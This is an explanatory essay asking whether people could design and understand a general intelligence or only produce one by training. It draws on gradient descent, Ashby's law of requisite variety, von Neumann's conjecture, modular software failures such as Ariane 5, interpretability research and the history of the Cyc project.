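# Whether people can design and understand a general intelligence, or only produce one by learning

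## What is being asked, and what "understood" can mean

A general intelligence is a system that does well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Humans are the usual example, and several companies are trying to build a machine with general intelligence. Researchers disagree about whether people could design such a machine the way engineers design a bridge, choosing each part for a stated purpose, or whether it can only come from an automatic process that tries many candidates and keeps the better ones. They also disagree about whether anyone could understand the result. People tend to argue both questions at once, although answering one does not settle the other.

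The dispute takes a concrete form in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a long calculation made up mostly of multiplication and addition. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The adjustable numbers in the calculation, called weights, determine what the network does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a model with 32 billion weights. Its training began with 5.5 trillion tokens of text and took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors. The team, based mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, released the data, the code, the training logs and intermediate versions of the model. Anyone can also open the file of weights, which is about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. But training set these numbers without anyone choosing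 them, and nothing in the file indicates what any of them is for.

The code that produces such a list is short. *nanochat* (2025), by the AI researcher and teacher Andrej Karpathy, covers every stage from raw text to a chat window in about 8,300 lines. The same code trained a model with 1.9 billion weights, or about 230,000 per line. The chip maker Cerebras claims that 565 lines are enough, on its own hardware, for models with well over 100 billion weights. These counts slightly understate the code involved, because they leave out the software libraries that the programs use. But Karpathy's 2026 post *microgpt* does without those libraries and gives the whole procedure for training and running a small language model in 200 lines of plain Python. In his view, everything a large model adds to this procedure is for efficiency.

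### How search sets the weights

The microgpt program trains on about 32,000 first names and then generates new ones. Its 4,192 weights start out random. At each step, the program takes a name from the list, goes through it letter by letter, and computes the probability the network gives to the actual next letter. It combines these probabilities into a single number, the loss, which is high when the network gave the correct letters low probabilities.

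Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. In Karpathy's example, the loss is L = ab + a, with a = 2 and b = 3, so L is 8. Raising a by 0.001 raises L by about 0.004, and raising b by the same amount raises L by 0.002, so the gradients are 4 and 2. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. If the step is 0.01 times the gradient, a falls to 1.96, b falls to 2.98, and L falls to about 7.80. The procedure then repeats with new gradients. In microgpt, a thousand such steps, with a refinement that adapts the step size for each weight, take about a minute on a laptop and reduce the loss from 3.3 to about 2.37. The network starts out no better than a blind guess among 27 symbols and ends up about as good as a guess among eleven. After training, it produces names like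 "karai" and "vialan".

Evolution is also a search. Mutation produces variants, those that leave more offspring become more common, and the cycle repeats. Evolution has no counterpart to the gradient, since mutations are not biased towards improvement and most that have any effect are harmful. Gradient descent is far quicker because it computes which way every weight should move. But both processes keep a part because the whole did better with it, and neither records why the part helped.

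So a language model has two components with different origins. People wrote the learning procedure, the code that adjusts the system during training. The learned content is what training leaves behind, which in a neural network means the values of the weights. Names often start with consonants and "q" tends to bring a "u" after it, and microgpt's output reflects such regularities, but no line of its code mentions them. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, drew the same line for networks that recognise objects in photographs: fewer than 100 lines of code define the network and its learning, and millions of weights hold what it has learned about the objects. (A billion plainly worded facts might be no easier to survey than a billion numbers, so the difficulty may not lie in the numbers as such.)

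### Five grades of understanding

Lillicrap and Kording say that they undeniably understand the code, but that neither they nor anyone they know understands how the trained network does its work. Lipton (2016) wrote in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that nobody understands even how the training procedures for modern neural networks work, since nobody can guarantee in advance that they will succeed on a new problem. They hardly disagree about the facts, but they use "understand" differently. Lillicrap and Kording mean that they can teach the procedure, vary it and put it to new uses, while Lipton wants a proof that it will work on a new problem. "Understand" can refer to at least five different accomplishments, which a very small program can illustrate.

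Two players face a pile of 21 counters and take turns removing one, two or three. Whoever takes the last counter wins. The program divides the number of counters by four and takes the remainder; if the remainder is zero, it takes one counter. A person might then be able to do any of the following:

1. Describe its parts. There is a division, a test for zero, and two possible instructions.
2. Predict its outputs with less work than running it. From 14 counters it will take two.
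3. Explain why it gives them. It leaves a multiple of four whenever it can, because the opponent then has to spoil the multiple and the program can restore it.
4. Prove a property of it. If it moves first from 21, it always wins: it leaves 20, and whatever number k the opponent removes, it removes 4 − k, so the pile shrinks by four each round and reaches zero on the program's turn.
5. Rebuild it from the explanation. Someone who has heard only "leave a multiple of four" can write the program afresh, and can also write the version for a game that allows five counters at a time, where the number is six.

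With a program this small, anyone who manages one of these five will soon manage the rest, so people usually use a single word for all of them. But when the program is different, a person may manage some without the others. Suppose that a search procedure, after many practice games, had produced a table of 21 entries giving the move for each size of pile: 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, and so on. The entries for multiples of four could be anything, since every move from those piles loses to a perfect opponent, and these arbitrary entries partly hide the pattern. It is easy to describe the table and to predict its moves, and a computer can prove that the table always wins from 21 by running through every possible game. None of this requires anybody to notice the rule of four, and a person who has only the table won't know how to play when the game changes to five counters at a time.

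A conventional chess program shows another way the grades of understanding differ. It looks a number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches with a formula, and picks the move that leads to the best score against the best replies. Its programmer can describe every part, explain any move in those terms, and write the program again from scratch. But she can't predict its next move against a strong opponent; if she could, she would play as well as it does. She could in principle calculate the move by hand, but if the program examines a hundred million positions per move, that would take her more than three years at one position a second.

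She can still be fairly sure that it will beat her. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) discusses this oddity using the former world champion Garry Kasparov as an example. Yudkowsky cannot guess Kasparov's moves any better than those of an ordinary grandmaster, but he expects Kasparov to win. He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city, where the passenger cannot predict any of the turns but is confident of the destination. Both predictions depend on knowing the person's goal and how capable they are. An artificial system's goal may be in doubt, so predicting the result it will reach and predicting the steps it will take need separate evidence.

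Lipton set out to show that machine-learning papers used the word "interpretable" freely, seldom defined it, and meant several different things by it. One meaning is simulatability, which requires that a person can hold the whole model in mind and step through its calculation in reasonable time. This is prediction by hand, and it depends mostly on size, so a large enough decision tree fails the test and a small neural network may pass it. Decomposability, a stricter form of description, requires each part of the model to have an intuitive meaning. Those meanings can mislead. In a simple statistical model of flu risk, for example, the number attached to vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure, and one example is a proof that training will settle on a unique answer. Lipton distinguished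 all three from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a result without showing how the model reached it, as when a program supports a diagnosis by pointing to similar tumours. He added that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency and explain themselves post hoc.

A post-hoc explanation can fit every output and still be false. Someone watching the counter game might say that the program works through all possible continuations and picks one that wins. This explanation fits every winning move, but the program never does that calculation. The difference is central to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025). Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the algorithms inside trained neural networks, and the paper requires an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers.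 Explaining, the third grade above, has the same requirement.

The gap can lead to deaths. Lipton describes a model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia, which gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. This matched the hospital records, because doctors had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. The model's accuracy on past records did not reveal the problem, so a person had to learn what the predictions were based on to find it.

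Researchers fully meet the first grade on this scale for every trained network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can read every weight, compute every output and alter any part at will, which physicists and biologists cannot do with the systems they study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi locate the gap in understanding using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes and why, by what algorithm, and in what physical form. People know a neural network's physical form almost perfectly, but know the other two levels poorly. Lillicrap and Kording set the standard for understanding at the fifth grade. They suggest that if a suitable language for describing trained networks existed, people could use it to write a strong image recogniser or Go player directly, without training. Copying the file of weights or running the training again would not count.

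### Short descriptions

Lillicrap and Kording tie understanding to compactness. Three rules are enough never to lose at tic-tac-toe, which allows 255,168 different games, and the two suspect that people can only understand what they can compress in this way. An exact mathematical measure of how far an object can be compressed is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. The 18-character Python instruction `print("01"*500000)` produces a million-character string by repeating "01" half a million times. For a million tosses of a fair coin, written as zeros and ones, almost certainly no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole string and prints it. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Changing the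 programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator from one language to the other.

Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of how hard a thing is to understand. A program that contains the training code, the training data and the random starting values can reproduce a network's weights, provided that the arithmetic runs the same way each time. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights therefore cannot be much more than the length of those three together. For a language model, the data make up nearly all of that length. But a network can also learn Go by playing only against itself. It needs no training data, the rules fit on a page, and a short formula can supply the random numbers. Its millions of weights therefore have a Kolmogorov complexity of some pages of code, but that does not make them easier to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly observe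 that a zip file is shorter than the original but no more enlightening. They treat an explanation as a special kind of compression, one that a person can use. A short description may be necessary for understanding, as Lillicrap and Kording believe, but it is not enough.

### Four claims

People who say that intelligence must be inscrutable may be asserting any of four things:

1. People cannot write a general intelligence directly.
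2. People cannot understand a general intelligence, however it came about.
3. Only search can produce a general intelligence.
4. A general intelligence can work although nobody understands it.

If only search can produce a general intelligence, then people cannot write one directly. The reverse follows only if we also assume that writing and search are the only two routes. "Search" here must mean an automatic procedure. Human designers also try things and keep what works, and if that counted as search, the third claim would apply to ordinary engineering too, such as designing a bridge.

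People may be able to understand a thing they cannot write. Evolution produced the reflex that keeps a person's gaze steady when the head turns, and Lillicrap and Kording cite it as a case where scientists should be good at building models. Whether people can write a thing they cannot understand depends on the grade of understanding. They can write what they cannot predict, as the chess programmer does. But if every part of a system has a stated purpose, its makers have at least the beginnings of an explanation, even if they number in the thousands and no one of them has all of it. So if people cannot explain a general intelligence even by working together, they cannot design one directly either.

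Whether only search can produce a general intelligence and whether people can understand one are independent questions. In the counter game, a search procedure could have found the remainder rule as easily as the table, and anyone could then have understood the rule it found.

The fourth claim, as stated, is already true, since human beings are general intelligences and function without anyone understanding how they work. If the second claim is true, the fourth also holds for any general intelligence that works. The fourth claim doesn't settle how far anyone could rely on a machine that no one understands, and it doesn't support the other three. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that machines now play Go and poker at a superhuman level and predict how proteins fold, and that no human knows how to program these abilities. Their observation is about what people know now, whereas the first two claims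 are about what people cannot do. Lillicrap and Kording, despite their doubts, allow that people may one day understand a network trained on photographs. They add that this may also be impossible, in which case researchers should start looking for a way to prove it.

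## Must anything intelligent be too complicated to understand?

In *The Third Law*, the historian of technology George Dyson (2019) lists three laws of artificial intelligence, the third of which implies that people cannot understand a general intelligence, however it came about. He credits one law to W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, who held that an effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. He credits another to the mathematician John von Neumann, who held that a complex system is its own simplest description, and that attempts to describe its behaviour formally only make things more complicated. The third law is that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently will be too complicated to understand.

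Dyson does not derive the third law from the other two, but they fit together into an argument:

1. To behave intelligently, a system must control a complicated environment.
2. A system that controls a complicated environment must be about as complicated as the environment.
3. No complete description of a complicated system is simpler than the system.
4. To understand a system, a person needs a complete description simpler than the system.

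If all four hold, and "complicated" means the same thing in each, then nobody can understand an intelligent system.

People could still build an intelligent machine without understanding it. Dyson calls this the loophole in the third law, since a person doesn't need to know fully how a brain works to build one that works. He means it as a warning to people who take comfort from the third law and suppose that superhuman machines must wait until science understands intelligence. He also thinks that no supervision by programmers can close the loophole, and that people will have to take a true AI on faith.

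### What Ashby proved

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) derived his law from a game. Two players, D for disturbance and R for regulator, use a table of outcomes. D picks a row, R sees it and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

With this table R can always get the outcome a, by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If R had only column α, D would decide whether the outcome was a, b or c. Ashby considers tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice, so R has to change its move whenever D does to keep the outcome the same. If such a table has nine rows and three columns, R can get the same outcome from at most three rows, because each of those rows needs its own column, so at least three different outcomes remain. In general, r rows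 and c columns give at least r/c outcomes. Ashby calls the number of distinguishable possibilities "variety". His law of requisite variety is that, on a logarithmic scale, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of D's moves minus the variety of R's. In an organism, D's moves might be disturbances such as cold or predators, and the outcomes that R tries to hold steady might be body temperature or the volume of blood.

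The proof compares a regulator with the disturbances it has to counter, not with the size of the system it controls. Ashby makes this point about very large systems such as economies and brains. He writes that the difficulty of regulating them usually comes from the variety of the disturbances, which tends to grow with size, and that people blame size because it is obvious. The variety may also be smaller than it seems, because disturbances often occur together. When a regulator's capacity is fixed, finding such regularities is the only way to improve its control.

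A bigger problem with the argument for the third law is that Ashby counts the moves a regulator can make, which is a poor measure of how complicated the regulator is. In one of his exercises, D and R each choose a whole number, the outcome is R − 2D, and R must make it 37. R needs a different response to each of D's infinitely many moves, and the rule R = 2D + 37 gives them all. He also describes a water bath with a thermostat, which at any moment may face a cold draught, sunshine or the immersion of a cold object. If 400 such events occur in a year, they can come in 3⁴⁰⁰ different sequences, about 10¹⁹¹, and perfect regulation requires as many sequences of responses, but a machine that follows a table with three entries can produce them all.

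The loose version of the law has critics within cybernetics too. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page by Heylighen and Joslyn, subtracts a further term for buffering, which removes variety without the regulator doing anything, as a tortoise's shell does. Heylighen and Joslyn deny that a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances. Their example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet finds food and escapes poisons in quite a complex environment. The example is weaker than it looks, because a bacterium that chooses between two actions a hundred times has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of actions. But its machinery is far simpler than its surroundings, which is enough to refute the version of the law that the argument needs.

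That version would be right if the correct responses followed no pattern at all, because the shortest regulator would then be a list with an entry for every disturbance. So the argument depends on a premise about the world, that the situations an intelligent system faces have too little pattern for any short set of rules to cover them. That premise may be true, but it does not follow from the law of requisite variety.

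### What von Neumann suggested

Von Neumann (1948), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, thought it possible that the simplest way to say what a visual analogy, or likeness between shapes, is would be to give the wiring of the visual part of the brain. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved that a finite network of idealised neurons, each of which either fires or doesn't, can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in words. Their theorem doesn't show whether anyone can describe what the eye and brain do. It is easy to define a triangle, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in them, and triangles suggested only by shading, and every such case makes the description longer. Recognising triangles is a tiny part of recognising shapes, which is itself a tiny part of recognising analogies.

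He suggested this as a possibility, about one kind of ability, and said he still believed that understanding the nervous system required a new logical theory. Dyson makes it the defining characteristic of complex systems in general. That makes the statement true by definition, so someone would have to show that an intelligent system must be complex in this sense. Pointing to a large variety of responses would not show this, as the water bath illustrates.

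Von Neumann also thought that without an advanced theory of automata, engineers were unlikely to build machines much more complex than those of 1948, and could not conceivably build one as complex as the human nervous system. This is close to the opposite of the loophole. Eight years later, Ashby described a way round the problem. He wrote that a person can specify a system too large for them to specify in detail by laying down general rules and a method for some other source to settle the details. In his example, the person wires up many electrical boxes, using a shuffled pack of cards to determine which terminals to connect. In neural network training, the data and the loss take the place of the cards. People trained networks to recognise objects in photographs without first defining a triangle or completing a theory of automata. Von Neumann's guess about vision has held up rather well,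 since the best working definition of "looks like a dog" that anyone has is a trained network's weights.

Von Neumann put the point more strongly in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which Arthur Burks later edited in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He roughly estimated that two billion nerve cells in the human brain do nothing except organise what a person sees. He now said that a very complicated device is simpler than a verbal description of what it does. He cited a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel in support, but admitted that he was "twisting a logical theorem a little".

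Burks knew of no such theorem, so he wrote to Gödel. He did know Gödel's result that a more powerful formal system can make some proofs much shorter, which seemed to suggest the opposite. Gödel had never discussed the matter with von Neumann, but guessed that von Neumann meant the theorem that nobody can define truth for a language within that language. In his reply, which Burks printed in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, Gödel explained that a description of what a mechanism does may therefore need more abstract concepts than a description of the mechanism itself. But he added that this implies nothing about the number of symbols, and that the description of what the mechanism does might well be shorter.

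Gödel then offered a better argument for von Neumann's conjecture. A universal Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that can run any program. No procedure can predict what it will do with every program, so a description that settled every question about its behaviour would have to list infinitely many cases, even though the machine itself has a short description. Very complicated finite devices might come near this extreme. The argument is sound, but it rules out only one of the five grades of understanding, the complete prediction of behaviour. Textbooks explain the universal machine in a few pages, and a student who has read them can build one.

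If "simplest" means "shortest", even the product of a long evolution may have a description simpler than itself. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a short program that runs a tournament among artificial organisms for a trillion years and then prints the winner. The program specifies the winner completely but doesn't help anyone understand how the winner works. The same is true of a short program that produces the network that learned Go by playing against itself.

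### Leaving things out

If an intelligent system were its own shortest complete description, people would lack a complete description of it, but they rarely need one. Ashby points out that an engineer who considered every atom in a bridge would never finish, so engineers treat girders as units, which the nature of girders happens to allow. His other example is an astrophysicist who asks what a cluster of 20,000 stars will do. The full answer would be volumes of numerical tables, but the astrophysicist usually wants to know something like whether the cluster will contract into a ball or spread out into a disc. Some mathematical methods can answer such questions without calculating the path of each star.

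The demand for a complete description is therefore the weakest premise in the argument for the third law. But only some simplifications work. A simplification in Ashby's sense treats several states of a system as one, and it gives a usable model if the merged states are enough to work out what happens next. In the counter game, the remainder rule merges the piles into four classes. The class of a pile and the number of counters a player takes are enough to work out the class of the next pile. Merging the piles into "large" and "small" would not work, because whether a large pile stays large depends on exactly how many counters it has.

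Gases and bridges allow enormous simplifications, but even then the omitted detail sometimes matters, as when a girder fails because of a crack too small to appear in the engineer's calculation. An intelligent system may not allow a simplification as good as the one used for the girder, but the argument from complexity doesn't rule one out, so people have to find out by examining actual systems.

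Ashby also defines size relative to the observer. He calls a system "very large" when it is too complex for a particular observer with particular resources, as a litre of gas was for a nineteenth-century physicist who wanted to track its particles. Other observers may manage better. The saying that a brain cannot understand itself, for example, leaves out the possibility that many brains, helped by computers, could study one.

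### Dividing the work

Large software is the usual example of something that only a group understands. The kernel of the Linux operating system, which shares out the computer's processor, memory and devices among running programs, passed 40 million lines of code in early 2025. A person reading a line every two seconds, day and night, would need two and a half years to finish, and by then programmers would have changed much of it. About 2,000 people contribute to each new version. More than half of the code is drivers, each of which operates a particular kind of hardware. The person who maintains a driver has to know the device and the rules for how the rest of the kernel uses the driver, but can ignore nearly everything else.

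In *CODE*, a conversation with Brockman, Dyson gives a more practical reading of Ashby's law than the third law does. He says no one could engineer something as complicated as the operating system Windows 95 from scratch. Its makers had to assemble it from components already known to work.

Ashby shows how much easier it is to set a machine correctly when its parts can be tested separately. In his example, a machine has 50 settings, each with 25 possible values, and only one combination is right. There are 25⁵⁰ combinations, about 10⁷⁰, which is too many for anyone to try. But if each setting belongs to an independent part that can be tested alone, 25 trials per part are enough, or 1,250 altogether. He remarks that people take this independence for granted because it is so common. Without it, turning the page of a book might switch off the lights and change the speed of the clock.

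In software, how independent the parts are depends on where programmers draw the boundaries between them. David Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, makes further versions of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. The obvious design has one module each for input, shifting, sorting and output. But every module then depends on how the lines are stored, so a programmer who changes the storage format has to change them all. In Parnas's alternative, only one module depends on the format, and the others call it to get, say, the third character of the second word in line five, so the programmer has to change only that module.

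A specification states what a module does and what it requires. With good specifications, a person can explain how a large system works by describing what each module contributes, without having read most of the code. Each module's programmers can explain the code inside it. The group therefore has the whole explanation even though no single person does, and anyone who doubts part of it knows which module to check.

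This fails when the specification omits something important. The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight, in June 1996, about 40 seconds after lift-off. The inquiry board traced the failure to a navigation module reused from Ariane 4. The module converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold values above 32,767. The number had always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and the number became too large. The backup computer ran the same program and had failed in the same way a moment earlier. The module's requirements had not included the new rocket's trajectory, so people who understood the module and people who understood the rocket could each do their work properly and still miss the problem.

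Sometimes a specification omits something that nobody thought mattered. A processor's specification gives the result of every instruction, but generally not how long it takes. To save time, processors predict which instructions will come next, start on them early, and discard the results if the prediction was wrong. In January 2018, researchers disclosed a family of attacks called Spectre that exploit this. The discarded work still affects which data the processor can fetch quickly, so a hostile program can deduce another program's secrets by measuring how long fetches take. Processors had worked this way for about twenty years, and their results matched the specification.

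A group can therefore explain a large system part by part and still be unable to guarantee that the whole works as intended. For a few programs, however, people have produced machine-checked proofs that the code meets its specification, though such a proof would not show that the specification left something out.

### When the designers lose track

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that groups keep even an explanation of how their programs work. In the chapter "Incomprehensible Programs" of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he observed that teams write large programs over many years, and that most of the original programmers have left or turned to other work by the time the programs come into use. Their successors make repairs without knowing all the reasons for what they are repairing, until no individual or small team understands the program. Organisations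 still rely on it for their decisions. Weizenbaum quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who described a programmer reaching the point where he no longer knows what a much-patched program will do and can only hope it works. Weizenbaum made an exception for programs based on a strong theory, such as DENDRAL, which used chemistry to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements.

Programmers had a purpose for every line of the programs Weizenbaum had in mind, but knowledge of those purposes lasts only if the programmers write it down and somebody keeps it up to date. The Linux kernel is far larger than those programs, and its maintainers still change it every day, so size alone does not make a program too complicated to understand.

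How hard it is to recover a lost explanation depends on the methods available. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tested the methods of brain research on something engineers already understood, the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its circuit, which made an exact simulation possible. The simulated chip had 3,510 transistors, while ENIAC, an example in von Neumann's Illinois lectures, had 20,000 tubes. Jonas and Kording had the chip run the opening of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and could record the state of every transistor throughout, a level of detail that neuroscientists don't have for a brain.

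Jonas and Kording first imitated studies of brain damage by disabling one transistor at a time to see which games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the rest mattered only to some of the games. Calling those that only *Donkey Kong* needed "*Donkey Kong* transistors" would be misleading, because no transistor is specific to that game. It may help with a simple operation, such as addition, that one game uses and another doesn't. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last dot on the screen, although their function was not to represent brightness. When they averaged the activity over regions of the chip, they got rhythms similar to those in recordings from brains. A statistical method for reducing all the activity to a few patterns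 did identify some real signals, including the clock that synchronizes the chip.

None of this led to the explanation that an engineering student learns, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form units that add or store numbers, and these units carry out a program's instructions one after another. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods find structure in the data without revealing how the chip processes information. They already had all the data, so collecting more would not have helped.

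The study is evidence that people may be able to understand a system even when good methods fail to explain it, because the methods failed on a chip that a small team had designed and understood. It is weaker evidence about brains, because the two researchers tested a selection of methods on three short stretches of activity, and brains are organised so differently from processors that a method might do better on them. Trained networks also differ from the 6502 in that a researcher has to discover what sort of parts they have, if any, whereas an engineer who knows how people design chips knows what sort of parts to look for.

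### Code without a human author

The distinction between designed and learned systems assumes that people write the code, which is becoming less true. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its language model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. These are the company's own figures, and they do not show how much of the code people read or understood. The worry that people cannot keep up appears in the title of a July 2026 paper by He and colleagues, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*.

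Code written by a model is much easier to read than a file of weights, because it is in an ordinary programming language, usually with sensible names and comments that give reasons. But those comments are post-hoc explanations until someone has checked them against the code, which takes time. If an AI system writes 3,000 lines an hour and a careful reviewer gets through 300, it takes ten reviewers to keep up. With fewer, no one would ever have understood part of the program, whereas Weizenbaum's programs became incomprehensible only after their authors left.

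The reviewers can save time as kernel developers do, by checking each module's specification and testing whether the module meets it, without reading the module's internals. This often works well, but the reviewers then depend, as the Ariane engineers did, on the specification including everything that matters.

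## Writing the knowledge in by hand

The argument from Ashby's law depended on how much pattern there is in the world, and a good deal of what people know seems to have very little. Tyres are usually black, but some bicycle tyres aren't, a muddy tyre looks brown, and nobody could work any of this out from a general principle. An adult knows tens of thousands of words, and most of them bring facts like these with them. A machine with general intelligence would need such facts too, which leads to a dilemma about how they get into it:

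- People write the facts into the source code. There are so many facts, with so many exceptions, that nobody can follow the code.
- The source code contains only a learning procedure, and the facts are learned content. The code can then be short and clear. But the code that trains today's language models is short and clear too, and nobody can read their weights.

According to the argument, nobody understands the machine either way. It claims that writing the facts in by hand would make the code too long to write and too long to follow. The Cyc project tested both claims for about forty years.

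### Expert systems and Cyc

In the 1970s and 1980s, many AI researchers built expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules to a narrow subject. They got the rules by interviewing specialists. Some were useful. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order required, and by one estimate this saved the company $40 million a year. But expert systems failed badly outside their subject. A medical program given a description of a car with reddish rust spots might diagnose measles, because none of its rules distinguished cars from patients.

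In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and his colleague Mary Shepherd set out to supply the missing common sense. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, compares the result to an expert system that covers all everyday objects and actions. The system contains facts that writers leave out because every reader knows them. For example, a person has to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

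Lenat thought that a program needed such knowledge before it could learn much by reading. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators. He believed that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such cases. So he planned to write about a million facts into Cyc by hand, and expected it to learn much of its eventual content through reading and machine learning, starting in the mid-1990s.

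Cyc's staff found facts to enter by reading passages of text at random and looking for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse because horses have heads and barns don't. Before entering this fact, a staff member would generalise it as far as they could while keeping it usually true, perhaps to "animals have heads". They would also add that an animal has only one head, keeps it for life, and doesn't share it with another animal. Cyc treats these facts as true by default, allows for exceptions such as the rare calf born with two heads, and files each fact under the contexts in which it is true.

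The staff member then writes the fact in a logical language. "People love their children" becomes:

∀x ∀y ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

In words, whenever a person x has a child y, x loves y. The idea of writing knowledge as logic is old. Wolfram (2023) remarks in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised it.

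Lenat and Marcus show how a program can reason with such facts. A person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the person is smiling. Six pieces of common sense are relevant:

1. People love their children.
2. It makes people happy to learn that someone they love has achieved something important.
3. People smile when something makes them happy.
4. Taking a first step is an important achievement.
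5. Anyone who sees an event knows who did what.
6. A daughter is one of a person's children.

The program assumes that the person is not smiling and then combines statements, two at a time, until it reaches a contradiction. Facts 1 and 6 imply that people love their daughters, so this person loves this daughter. By fact 5 the person knows that she has walked, which is an important achievement by fact 4. The person is therefore happy by fact 2, and smiling by fact 3. This contradicts the assumption, so the program rejects it and answers yes. Anyone who asks why gets the list of steps the program actually took, so the explanation is a real one and not constructed afterwards.

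The answer can still be wrong, because each fact is only usually true. Lenat and Marcus therefore call the result a strong argument rather than a proof, and warn that longer chains are more likely to fail. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all hundred would hold only 37% of the time. To handle this, Cyc collects arguments for and against an answer and compares them.

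### What forty years of writing produced

By 1995, Lenat reported about a million hand-written facts, which used about 100,000 concepts and had taken a hundred person-years. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes Yuxi Liu's history of the project, which puts the eventual total at about 30 million facts, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That works out at roughly eight minutes and $7 per fact. The staff kept the number of facts down by generalising. Separating the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing from each other would otherwise have taken about a hundred million rules, such as a rule that no moose is a mouse. The staff instead connected Cyc to the biologists' classification and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one falls inside the other.

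Lenat and Marcus write that larger teams at Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, generally got less done in total than smaller ones, partly because their work was less coherent.

Cyc's reasoning turned out to need as much handwork as its facts. Its language can express nearly anything that English can, including what one government believes another government wants, but no known general method reasons quickly in such a language. So the programmers wrote more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoners. One of them stores a list of every place that contains a given place, so that Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without working through the chain of places in between. When Cyc was too slow at a task, the staff asked experts what shortcuts they used, and often turned the answer into another reasoner. A general reasoner remained as a last resort. The team switched it off about ten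 years before Lenat and Marcus wrote about it, after noticing that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row.

Cyc could work out how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had, although nobody had entered that fact. An early prototype found mistakes in personnel records, such as employees listed as hired before they were born. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors could ask in ordinary English for patients suited to a study, and Cyc was meant to explain each selection. But the learning that Lenat had expected in the 1990s never took over. In 2023, the staff were still checking every fact by hand before it went in. Liu concludes that Cyc failed as an attempt at general intelligence.

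Cyc's exact capabilities are hard to judge. In 2015, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who is sympathetic to the approach, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes its reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm and suggests that this may be because the system is closed to outsiders. Meanwhile, learned systems overtook Cyc on the kind of problem it was built to solve. By 2019, networks trained on large amounts of text and then on examples of the task correctly answered more than 90% of a standard set of puzzles like the one about the police and the demonstrators. Whether this amounts to common sense is debatable, but Lenat had been too pessimistic about what statistics could do.

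Cyc gives some support to the claim that the code would be too long to write. Thirty million facts were not enough, and nobody knows how many would be enough. Some of the missing knowledge may not fit the method at all. Lenat and Marcus concede that what a cat looks like, or how to use a can opener, may be impossible to express even in English. As in von Neumann's problem with triangles, people can recognise a cat but don't know what to write down to describe it.

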